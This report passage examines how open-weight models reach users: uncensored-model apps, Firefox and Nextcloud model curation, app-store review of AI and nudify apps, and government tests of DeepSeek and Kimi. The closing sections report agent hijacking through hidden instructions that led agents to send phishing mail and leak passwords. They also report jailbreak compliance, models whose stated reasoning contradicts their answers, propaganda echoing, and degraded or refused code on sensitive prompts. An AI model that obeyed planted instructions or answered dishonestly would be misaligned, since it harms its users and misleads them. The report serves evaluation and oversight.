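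A language model classified the repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgements. This is a weakness because the filtering removes 96% of the candidates. If the model wrongly accepted just 1% of the roughly 43,000 other repositories, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be mistakes. The search also missed some genuine cases, since GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query and private projects don't appear. The true total could be well above or below 1,643.

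General chatbots make up 37% of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each account for 16%. The rest include role-play, fiction and coding tools. The document programs are surprising, because summarizing or sorting files doesn't obviously require a model that never refuses. Some of their developers may have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to process a violent court report. Others may have chosen the model that was easiest to install.

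The researchers judged 411 applications, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious, which they define as designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last part of this definition is broad enough to include some adult fiction. They labelled the other 1,232 applications "ambiguous" because their functions could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The study had no category for harmless applications, so its results can't show what share of this software is legitimate.

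Most of the applications are also small. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or an average of seven each. The malicious ones include two hacking tools that one GitHub user built on a Dolphin model. 10a Labs notes that such tools need no further changes to the model. The developer makes the app a hacking tool by supplying its instructions, connected tools and interface.

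### Does easy installation drive use?

10a Labs concludes that the growth of these applications depends more on how easily developers can get a model than on how many models exist. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Part of the evidence is that this acceleration began before the supply of stripped models surged, so the extra supply can't have started it.

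The other evidence is that Ollama appears more often than direct Hugging Face downloads in the applications' descriptions (43% to 14%), and that the Dolphin family, which Ollama lists, has a 30% share.

This explanation is plausible and fits how developers behave elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues found developers loading flagged models by name without any checks, which suggests that convenience matters a lot to them. But the study shows only that easy installation is correlated with use, which could have several other explanations.

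Hartford has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, and Dolphin was well known early on, so Ollama may have listed Dolphin because developers already wanted it. In that case, they might have used it nearly as much without the listing.

The 43% is also hard to interpret because Ollama can run files from Hugging Face too, so a developer who mentions Ollama may never have used its catalogue.

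The researchers also had no comparison group, because they didn't count new applications that use ordinary models. Those applications may have multiplied just as fast in 2025, when AI coding tools made it much easier to write any kind of app. If they did, the growth has little to do with stripped models in particular.

The number of applications may not be a good measure of use. Models from another producer, huihui-ai, power only 109 applications, but these have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. Measured by stars, apps built on these less convenient models attracted much more interest on average.

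Data from outside the study are consistent with 10a Labs' conclusion but don't settle it. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* examined Ollama servers that their owners had left open to the internet. The servers were scattered across many networks, but Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every counting method the researchers used. Prominent listings could explain this, but so could the fact that large companies made and advertised all three.

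A better test would follow individual models before and after Ollama added them to its library, and compare them with similar models it didn't add. If the number of new applications jumped only for the added models, the case that ease of installation caused the increase would be much stronger. Ollama has the download records to run this test.

### Mozilla picks the models that Firefox runs

Firefox runs small models on the user's device for narrow jobs. One describes images in PDF files for people who can't see them, and another suggests which open tabs belong together. Ziade (2025), one of the engineers, writes in *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* that the image model has 180 million parameters and takes up less than 200 MB. He adds that every decision began with whether a feature could run locally. Firefox's conversational assistant needs larger models, which run on servers.

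Mozilla trained the image model as well as choosing it. Its engineers found gender stereotypes and cultural assumptions in the two public collections of captioned images they were using. They had GPT-4o write more neutral captions, then built an app in which people corrected the model's descriptions, and retrained the model on the corrections. Ziade says the team spent more time cleaning data than improving the model's design, and that a smaller model trained on better data beat a larger one trained on messy data.

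He gives no error rates, so it is unclear how accurate the descriptions became. Accuracy matters a great deal because a blind reader can't compare a description with the picture. Using GPT-4o may also have passed some of its errors on to the new model, although the human corrections should have caught some of them.

By default, Firefox downloads models from a curated list on Mozilla's own hub. Mozilla's *Running the pipeline API* explains that the browser fetches a file only if its web address is on a list of allowed addresses and not on a list of forbidden ones. Mozilla can approve a whole account, one model or a single version of a model. Developers can ask Mozilla to approve others, and they can switch off the check on their own computers to experiment.

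Browser extensions, which outside developers write for Firefox, face the same limits. Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API* allows them to use models from Mozilla's hub and from two Hugging Face accounts, Mozilla's own and Xenova. Those two accounts offer more than a thousand models, and Mozilla is unlikely to have tested them all. Approving an account also covers whatever it uploads later. Mozilla vouches for particular models in its own features, but for extensions it mostly vouches for publishers.

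Firefox also limits the damage a bad file could do by running models in a separate process with as few privileges as possible, according to Mozilla's *Architecture*. The same document describes a hash check for some of the software that runs the models. For the model files, it mentions only records of size, version and a server-supplied tag, which Firefox uses to see whether its copy is out of date. If the model files have no hash check, anyone who broke into an approved account could swap a file. The document may simply not mention an existing check, and if there is none, adding one would be simple.

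Mozilla can replace a model quickly. According to *Models management*, it sets a new version number on its servers, and users' browsers download that version without a Firefox update. Few integrators have anything this close to a recall. The same mechanism lets Mozilla change how a feature behaves without any action by the user, so it helps that the settings are public. *Firefox AI Runtime* shows which model and version each feature uses, which sources are allowed or forbidden, and the lists of blocked words used to filter the models' output.

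A small team could copy the address list and the fixed version numbers in an afternoon. Rebuilding training data takes much more work, and Mozilla had the advantage of a narrow task. Its model writes short captions, which can mislead people, but an app that bundles a general chatbot has far more to check, including how the chatbot responds to a teenager in crisis and whether it promotes false cures.

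### Nextcloud grades openness

Nextcloud doesn't restrict its users to approved models. It publishes an Ethical AI Rating for each way of adding AI to its software. Nextcloud's *Overview* sets out three conditions:

- The software for running and training the model is open source.
- Anyone can download the trained model and host it themselves.
- The training data is available and free to use.

A feature that meets all three gets a green label. Two earn yellow, one earns orange, and a feature that meets none is red.

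Text processing with one of Meta's Llama models, run through Ollama, gets a yellow label from Nextcloud because it meets two of three conditions. Nextcloud counts the software as open source, and Meta lets people download Llama, but Meta hasn't released the training data.

| Feature and route | Open software | Free model | Free training data | Data stays on premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
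| Text, Llama through Ollama | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yellow |
| Text, Llama 3.1 through Nextcloud's own app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Green |
| Text, OpenAI's service | No | No | No | No | Red |
| Speech to text, Whisper run locally | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yellow |
| Speech to text, Whisper on Replicate's servers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yellow |

The second row is probably a mistake. Meta hasn't published the training data for Llama 3.1 either, so by Nextcloud's rules the label should be yellow. Elsewhere in the table, Nextcloud gives Llama as an example of a model for generating images, which Llama can't do. Nobody seems to have checked every entry, even though all the criteria can be checked against public information. Ratings of how models behave would be much harder to keep accurate.

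The two rows for Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight model for turning speech into text, are both yellow, even though one option keeps recordings on the organization's own server and the other sends them to an outside company. Privacy has its own column and doesn't affect the colour. An administrator who looked only at the colours could send recordings of confidential meetings to a third party, believing the two options were equally good.

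The colour doesn't measure honesty or safety. A model could invent half its answers and still be rated green if its developer had published everything. The yellow label for Ollama applies to running models through Ollama, with Llama only as an example, so an administrator who loaded Dolphin instead would see the same label. OpenAI's service is rated red regardless of how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

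Nextcloud addresses one aspect of model behaviour. It adds a note to a model's rating if it happens to find major bias in the model or its training data, such as racial discrimination in face recognition, but the table in its documentation has no column for such notes. Nextcloud says it leaves out copyright and energy use because they are too hard to measure objectively, and it advises users to look into the consequences for their own case.

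Openness is still worth grading because researchers can search public training data for bias or falsehoods, and an organization that hosts its own model can keep using a version it has tested. The problem is that Nextcloud describes the rating as a way to judge how "transparent, open, and trustworthy" an AI product is, and most people take a green light to mean that they can go ahead. Calling it an openness rating would fix much of this. Nextcloud could also add a column that states whether anyone has tested the model's answers, and link to the results.

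### Should a default carry a higher duty?

Leaving the law aside, there is a good case that a developer who makes a model the default owes users more than one who merely lists it. People who accept a default usually haven't made their own choice and are relying on the developer. Someone who types the full name of an obscure model probably knows something about it, but the people who know least about models are the most likely to accept the default.

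A default is also easier to check. Nobody could carefully test every model on Ollama, but an app has only one default, and a single round of tests protects everyone who accepts it. Mozilla was able to rebuild the training data for one captioning model, but it could hardly have done the same for the thousand or more models that extensions can use.

A recommendation is also a claim that people act on. Nextcloud says its rating can simplify the choice for most of its users, so it expects them to rely on the colours. It should therefore make sure that the colours are correct and that people understand what they mean.

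The most serious objection is that a higher duty could discourage developers from recommending anything. A volunteer who feared blame for a bad default might replace it with a long list sorted by downloads. Users would choose by download count, which attackers can inflate, as they almost certainly did with the fake Privacy Filter. An imperfect recommendation from someone who has tried the model is better than such a list. The duty therefore has to be light enough for a volunteer to meet. It could require a reasonable effort and an honest account of what the developer checked, but not a guarantee that the model is safe.

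Truly neutral listings are also hard to find. Ollama (2026) opens its introductory guide with the command to run Gemma 3, then lists a few example models. It never calls them recommended, but newcomers will naturally start there. If the duty depended on the word "recommended", developers could avoid it by dropping the word. A better test is which model people get if they follow the instructions and change nothing.

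Catalogue operators can fairly reply that they don't know what a model will be used for. Ollama can't judge whether Dolphin is suitable for an app because it can't tell which apps will use it, though the integrator can make that judgment. But Ollama does know which of its official models have had their safeguards removed, and it could say so in the short description of each one.

In the text on Ollama, Dolphin's creator compares the model to a knife, a gun or a car, and holds users responsible for whatever they generate with it. That is reasonable for an adult who picks a model labelled "uncensored", but much less so for someone whose app installed Dolphin by default and never showed them the name.

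The uncertainty about 10a Labs' inference only slightly weakens the case for a higher duty. If defaults have less influence than the study suggests, fewer people are affected, but the app's developer has still chosen the model for those who accept the default.

Some duties should apply to every model an app lists, because malware does the same damage whether or not anyone recommended the file. Developers should take on more duties as they make more of the choice for their users.

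| What the developer does | What users can reasonably expect | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a model | An accurate description and no known malware | Scan uploads, name the maker, state whether safeguards have been removed, act on reports |
| Recommends or grades it | A reason for the recommendation | All of the above, and explain what the label measures, who checked it and when |
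| Bundles it or makes it the default | A model that someone has tried in this app | All of the above, and test the exact file, fix its version and replace it if a serious fault appears |

A small integrator can cover much of the first row by choosing a catalogue or hub that already scans its files. Explaining a recommendation takes a sentence or two, such as "We chose this model because it runs on older phones. We have not tested its medical advice." Pinning the version takes one line of code. Testing takes the most work, but a small team can run a modest set of questions its users are likely to ask. A developer who can't do that could ask users to choose between a few plainly described models, with none selected in advance.

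## App review at Google Play and the Apple App Store

Most phone apps reach users through Google Play or the Apple App Store. Both stores review apps before listing them and can remove them later, so they can put pressure on integrators in a way that model hubs can't. Both hold an app's developer responsible for what its AI features produce, even if someone else trained the model.

### Google's rule on what AI features generate

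Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that create images or video from a prompt. Developers must prevent their apps from generating anything that Google Play's other rules prohibit, including material that exploits children or enables deception. Users must also be able to report offensive content within the app, and Google expects developers to use those reports to improve their filters.

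A report button can send only the answer that the user chooses to report, so it need not conflict with PocketLLM's promise that no data goes to the cloud.

In its guide to the policy, Google says developers are responsible for preventing content that "can deceive users or enable dishonest behaviors". Its examples are mostly about people using AI to deceive others, such as fake recordings for scams, forged official documents and demonstrably false election content. None of the examples describes a chatbot that invents a source or agrees with a user's mistake. Google could apply the rule to such answers, but a developer can't tell from the guide whether it does.

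The policy also leaves out some apps that could easily mislead people. It doesn't cover an app whose only feature is summarizing documents, or a productivity app that uses AI to improve an existing feature, such as suggesting email drafts. Small open-weight models suit these jobs well. A summarizer that invents a conclusion can do damage because people read the summary instead of the document. These apps must still follow Google's other rules, but they don't need the report button.

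### What Google asked for in August 2026

On 25 August 2026 Google Play explained how it handles apps that could create intimate images of people without their consent. Aquino (2026), Google's senior director of trust and safety for Play, writes in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that the company tests apps repeatedly after launch because AI features can be less predictable than other software.

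Google wants reviewers to have test accounts that open every AI feature, including those that are paid or limited to certain countries. It also advises developers to keep records of the safety prompts and unusual cases they have tried, such as proof that the underlying model refuses requests for explicit edits or deepfakes. Aquino calls these measures "enhanced requirements" but presents them as ways to avoid delays, so it is unclear whether Google would reject an app for lacking records.

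In practice, the integrator is responsible for testing the model, because Google asks about the copy the app runs, which the original developer's published tests may not cover. An integrator that saves its test prompts and the model's answers can show them to Google and use them to check what the model card leaves out.

Aquino also warns developers not to rely exclusively on the model's own safety filters. He recommends two extra layers:

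- **Checking the input.** The app puts distinctive markers around the user's text, so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. The app can also block some requests outright.
- **Checking the output.** The app examines each result before showing it, and discards anything unsafe.

The output check is probably more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Markers only help the model recognize where the user's text begins and ends, so a cleverly worded request may still work. In an offline app, however, using a second model to check the output takes up more of the phone's memory.

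A case from April 2026 shows why the advice matters. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist to test a chatbot app by Masaki Matsushita, a developer in Tokyo. The app generated images with Grok, a model from xAI. TTP's *Dangerous by Design* describes how the app turned a picture of a clothed woman into a partly nude one. Matsushita said that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the app's moderation settings. A few test prompts before release would probably have revealed the problem.

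An integrator that bundles an open-weight model has an advantage over Matsushita because test results for a pinned model file remain valid as long as the app's settings and instructions stay the same. xAI can change Grok on its servers at any time, which may make old test results useless.

The August post is mainly about images, which many small models can't produce. For other risks, Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* encourages developers to follow the company's security framework and a red-teaming guide from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

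### Apple's rules on content and components

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* make developers responsible for everything in their apps, including adverting networks and software kits from other companies. The examples don't include AI models, but "everything" covers a bundled one. The developer is therefore responsible for the model's bad answers, even if Google trained it or a volunteer compressed it.

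In June 2026 Apple made developers explicitly responsible for removing content that breaks its rules. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes the new text. If Apple finds such content, it will ask the developer to remove it and submit a plan to improve. Depending on the developer's reply, Apple may remove the app until it improves. For egregious or repeated violations, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer from its program.

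Apple wrote this rule for apps in which users post things, and on 16 October 2026 it revised the rule to name "AI content creation apps" as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that these apps need a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Some of this makes little sense for a private chatbot on one person's phone, where there are no other users to block and no posts to delete. The developer would instead have to change the model, the filter or the instructions to keep the app from repeating an objectionable answer.

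Rijo also found that Apple's summary is stricter than the rule. The summary says apps must "proactively prevent" intimate images made without consent. The rule lists such images among several challenges and says that developers without appropriate safeguards "may" be in violation. A developer who reads only one could misjudge what Apple expects.

### Does the disclosure rule cover a model on the phone?

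Apple's privacy rules also require developers to disclose where they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first, according to CNET's *Apple's New App Store Rules Take Aim at Personal Data Sharing With AI*. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* notes that Apple already restricted sharing personal data without permission before it added AI by name.

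The rule almost certainly doesn't apply if Gemma runs on the phone and the conversation stays there. Gemma is "third-party AI" in the sense that someone other than the app's developer made it, but the rule is about sharing data, and in this case Google receives none. A message from Apple's reviewers, which a developer posted on the Apple Developer Forums in February 2026, supports this reading. In it, the reviewers tell developers whose apps don't send user data to a third-party AI service to confirm this in a reply and add it to their review information.

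An integrator can save time by including that statement in its first submission. The developer who posted the message had already updated the app's privacy policy and added a consent screen, but Apple rejected the app again.

The rule would apply if the app sent hard questions to a model on a company's server. It might also apply if the app attached conversations to crash reports that an outside AI service analysed. If an app claims to run on the user's device, that has to be true of the whole app, not just the main model.

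Even where the rule applies, it requires apps to disclose only who receives users' data. It doesn't require an offline app to name its model, the company that trained the model, or the person who compressed it.

### Grok and the "nudify" apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear nude. Both stores prohibit these apps, and their efforts to remove them in 2026 are a good test of app review.

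Grok was the most prominent case. In January, users of the social network X repeatedly got Grok to alter photos of women, and sometimes minors, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that three US senators and several advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Apple threatened to remove Grok, MacRumors reports, but both stores kept it. X first limited image generation to paying users and later said it would block such edits.

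When TTP tested the Grok app in April, it refused to undress people in uploaded photos. Apple's threat may have contributed to this, but so may investigations by regulators in Britain, the European Union and California. Grok was still in both stores on 3 December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026).

Matsushita's app produced a nude image with Grok in the same round of tests in which Grok's own app refused. Fixing one app therefore didn't fix the model for other developers who used it. Similarly, if a store forced one developer to add a filter to an app that uses an open-weight model, other apps with that model would not change.

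In January, TTP searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and tested the results, along with apps on a list from CNBC. It found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. 38 of these were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps in total. In April, it tested the top ten results for seven search terms and found that about 40% of the apps could digitally undress women.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that the stores remove 13 listings, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). MacDailyNews' *Apple purges AI 'nudify' apps from App Store* (2026) reported that Apple began removing apps within days. But in October, TTP still found 135 apps across the two stores, using test accounts registered to 13-year-olds. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026)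 gives the count and Apple's response.

| 2026 | What outsiders found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 apps on Google Play, 47 in the App Store | Google removed 31; Apple said it removed 28 |
| April | 20 of 49 apps tested on Google Play, 18 of 46 in the App Store | Google removed 7; Apple removed 15 |
| July | San Francisco objected to 5 apps on Google Play, 8 in the App Store | Apple began removing apps |
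| October | 135 apps across both stores | Apple said it had already removed 28 and acted on others that broke its rules |

These numbers show that dozens of apps passed review and stayed listed until someone outside the stores complained. They don't show what share of bad apps gets past review, because TTP went looking for bad apps. They also don't prove that the problem grew, since TTP used different methods each time.

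Apple blames developers who change their apps after approval, which is a good explanation for a network of apps that the research group AI Forensics uncovered. The apps looked like ordinary tools, such as hairstyle editors, but some users who arrived through certain adverts saw a hidden web page that made sexual images. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the researchers linked 444 app records to the network. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in the App Store. Apple removed 19 after the magazine WIRED sent it the web addresses involved, and Google had removed most of its listings before WIRED asked.

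The explanation is less convincing for many of the apps in TTP's January and April tests. Those apps undressed people when a tester typed a plain request into an ordinary feature. Some developers may have added the feature after approval, but others, like Matsushita, seem not to have known what their app could do, which a reviewer would have discovered by trying one such request.

The stores also profit from these apps, since they take up to 30% of in-app purchases. The apps in TTP's January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, although many also have legitimate uses. Sherman, who campaigns against such apps, cites a figure of $3.9 billion, but it includes Grok, and most Grok customers presumably pay for its other uses.

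On 18 November three senators asked Apple and Google how they monitor apps after approval, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). They gave the companies until 9 December to answer.

### What a reviewer can't see

Nudify apps should be relatively easy to catch, because a reviewer can usually recognize the problem in a single picture. Checking how a language model behaves is much harder.

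If an app downloads its model, a reviewer can test only the file available at the time of review. The developer or the operator of the model catalogue can later replace that file without releasing a new version of the app. Apple's October revision prohibits adding features that weren't in the version Apple reviewed, but it is unclear whether a new model counts as a feature when the app's buttons and menus stay the same. A careful integrator would pin the model's hash and mention any change of model in its next review notes.

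Some apps let users load any GGUF file, and a reviewer can't test every model someone might run. Google's list of exempt apps doesn't include this kind. Read literally, Google's policy makes the developer responsible for whatever the app generates, even with a Dolphin model that the user found on Hugging Face. The developer can still provide a report button and an output filter that works with any model. But people who choose a model that doesn't refuse requests may object to the filter, and they can often use a desktop program instead.

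**Rare failures.** Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations. A reviewer who tries 50 conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing one, and would need to try about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the app's users have 10,000 conversations a day, about ten of those conversations will include a dangerous answer. Google's repeated tests make detection more likely, but user reports are likely to reveal rare failures sooner, because users have far more conversations than any reviewer could.

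An AI tutor that dishonestly accepts a child's wrong answer breaks no rule against obscene, violent or illegal content. To notice the mistake, a reviewer would have to know the subject and insist on a wrong answer. Apple does prohibit "false information and features", but its examples are things like fake location trackers. Every language model sometimes states falsehoods, so if Apple applied the rule literally, it would have to remove every chatbot.

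Apple's medical rules are stricter. Drug dosage calculators must come from an approved body, such as a manufacturer, hospital or university, or have approval from a medical regulator. Apps must also remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. But a general chatbot can answer questions about doses even if its developer never submitted it as a dosage calculator. The developer could have it decline such questions, or at least test its answers.

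### The power to remove an app

The threat of removal gets results. One developer in Poland released a fix for his Android app within days of hearing from TTP in January. Two of the apps that produced nude images in January no longer did so in April, although they still put women in bikinis. Developers can't ignore a message from Apple or Google if they want to stay in business, but they can easily miss a model hub's warning.

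Removing an app from the store also protects people who have never heard of open weights or model cards, because they don't need to judge the model themselves.

But the stores don't always agree on what is acceptable. TTP found one face-swapping app rated for all ages on Google Play and for 17 and over on the App Store, and another app rated for 13 and over on Google Play and for 9 and over on the App Store. A third app's lawyer said Google investigated it after TTP's January report and found nothing wrong, but TTP continued to call it a nudify app. Part of the disagreement is about whether a picture of someone in a bikini is sexual, so a small developer can't be sure which filter will satisfy a reviewer.

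App review decisions can also be hard to understand. In March 2026, Apple quietly blocked updates to popular apps for building software with AI unless developers made changes, according to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*.

The worst outcome for a small developer is losing the whole account. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, wrote the guidelines and says he kept them vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his criticism that, as Apple now uses them, "the gray area becomes a trap." Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to decide on terminations for dishonesty, but App Review has been issuing them itself since about the middle of 2026. In one case, Apple accused the developer of an AI photo app of a pattern of misleading behaviour without citing an app,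 a date or a screenshot.

This is Shoemaker's account, and Apple may have had evidence that it left out of the letter. But even a low error rate would affect many developers. Apple terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year, according to its developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, about 1,900 developers lost their accounts unfairly. Apple doesn't say there how many terminations it reversed.

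The stores' treatment of Grok makes this harder to defend. xAI, a large company, had time to fix a problem that led to investigations on two continents. In its June rule, Apple promises other developers a similar chance to submit a plan, unless the violation is egregious or repeated. The stores should give that chance to integrators who chose a faulty model by mistake, and save immediate termination for those who deliberately hid something. In either case, the stores should send the developer the prompt and the answer that caused the complaint, because developers can't reliably fix a failure without reproducing it.

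Stores could also ask developers to declare which model an app uses, with its version, source and hash. If a copy turned out to be faulty, the store could find every app that had declared it and warn the developers. A developer could lie about a downloaded model, but the store could check the hash of a bundled one automatically. The declaration would take a small team a few minutes. Developers should be able to update the declaration for a downloaded model without waiting for another review. Otherwise, users would have to keep a model with a known fault until Apple or Google approved its replacement.

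## Government tests of DeepSeek and other open models: checking for honesty

App-store reviewers see a model only briefly, and few of them could tell whether its answers about medicine or history are true. Government testers have more time and more specialists, and they can publish one set of results that all the model's integrators can use. Their best-known tests are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew widespread attention in January 2025.

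### What an honesty test measures

Suppose someone asks a model what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when Chinese soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. A tester could look for several kinds of failure:

- The answer is false, for example because it denies that anyone died.
- The answer is accurate in English but false in Chinese.
- The model refuses to answer, or gives only the Chinese government's view.
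- The model describes the killings in its written reasoning, then answers that it has no information.

A model can give a false answer without being dishonest, because it may have learned from text that was wrong. An answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning is stronger evidence of dishonesty. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that reasoning. But it doesn't always accurately show how the model reached its answer, so even a clear contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty.

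The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. According to the copy of CEPA's article posted on StopFake, DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this problem. Seven questions are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

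The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports that DeepSeek's answers also became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek gave fairly neutral answers about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 and the riots there in 2007.

The slant also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports how models answered questions about human rights, opposition and minorities outside China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. The country's relationship with China made no difference, so a civics tutor for Brazilian schools built on either model could repeat party messaging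 without ever mentioning China.

### How the US government tested DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version of R1 named R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks).

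CAISI tested political honesty with 190 questions that the models answered in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checked the answers for inaccurate and misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models.

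That ratio sounds more alarming than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. In English, at least, V3.1 repeated few of the claims CAISI was looking for. But a low score doesn't mean the answers were informative, because a model may avoid repeating propaganda by refusing to answer.

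CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents, which are models that can act, for example by reading and sending email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides an instruction in the material the agent reads, such as "forward all passwords to this address", to try to make the agent obey it instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

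R1-0528 was also easier to jailbreak. With a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

An integrator needs to read these results separately because the importance of each depends on the app. Hijacking hardly matters for an offline chatbot with no tools, but could be disastrous for an app that manages someone's email. Political slant does more damage in a history tutor than in an email sorter.

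### The newest figures

CAISI repeated the political test in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. It measured a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. CAISI reported scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The model's score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

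Other testers have found much less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, and reports that the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The two tests used different questions and models. A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers may also have filters that someone who downloads the weights won't get.

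CAISI's later evaluations have moved away from honesty:

| Model | Published | Political honesty | Resistance to hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Tested | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Tested | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No results | Tested |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | No results | No results |

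The results on hijacking have improved. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. Against new attacks invented by an automated system, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

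NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, and now calls the centre CAISSI. Other governments have also concentrated on hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at cyberattacks. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. That ability was more than twice the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

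Governments reasonably prioritize tests of hacking ability, since one capable attacker can hurt thousands of people. But the developer of a homework app learns little from how well a model breaks into browsers.

### CrowdStrike's experiment with sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike, found that a model's politics can affect work unrelated to politics.

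CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 and several Western models to write computer code. It first measured how often each model's code had security flaws when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. It then added politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the task, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), according to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*. The researchers used the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1. HealSecurity reports that they gave each model 30,250 prompts and checked the code for ten categories of flaw.

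Without the sensitive words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that the rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described R1 as a coding agent for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's headline figure, a rise of "up to 50%", is a relative increase, which would take 19% to about 28.5%. It is the upper limit across many combinations of words, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

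TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that R1 also refused to write any code for half of the politically sensitive prompts. A refusal is inconvenient but obvious to the developer, whereas a missing password check can go unnoticed for years.

CrowdStrike suggests one of several possible explanations, "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave worse in others. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to give approved political answers and, in doing so, unintentionally taught it to associate words like "Uyghur" with something negative. The model would then do worse work whenever those words came up.

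Someone could also have sabotaged the model. The experiment can't rule this out, but a saboteur would probably have wanted a bigger effect than eight percentage points.

A more ordinary explanation is that the rest of the prompt changed too. The Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system, which could itself affect the code. A cleaner test would keep the control system and change only the location, for example to Norway. Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present* describes one closer comparison by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike asked for an app for a Uyghur community, and every version lacked basic login controls. The flaws were much less serious when it made the same technical request for a football fan site. This makes the political explanation more likely, although the two apps still had different subjects.

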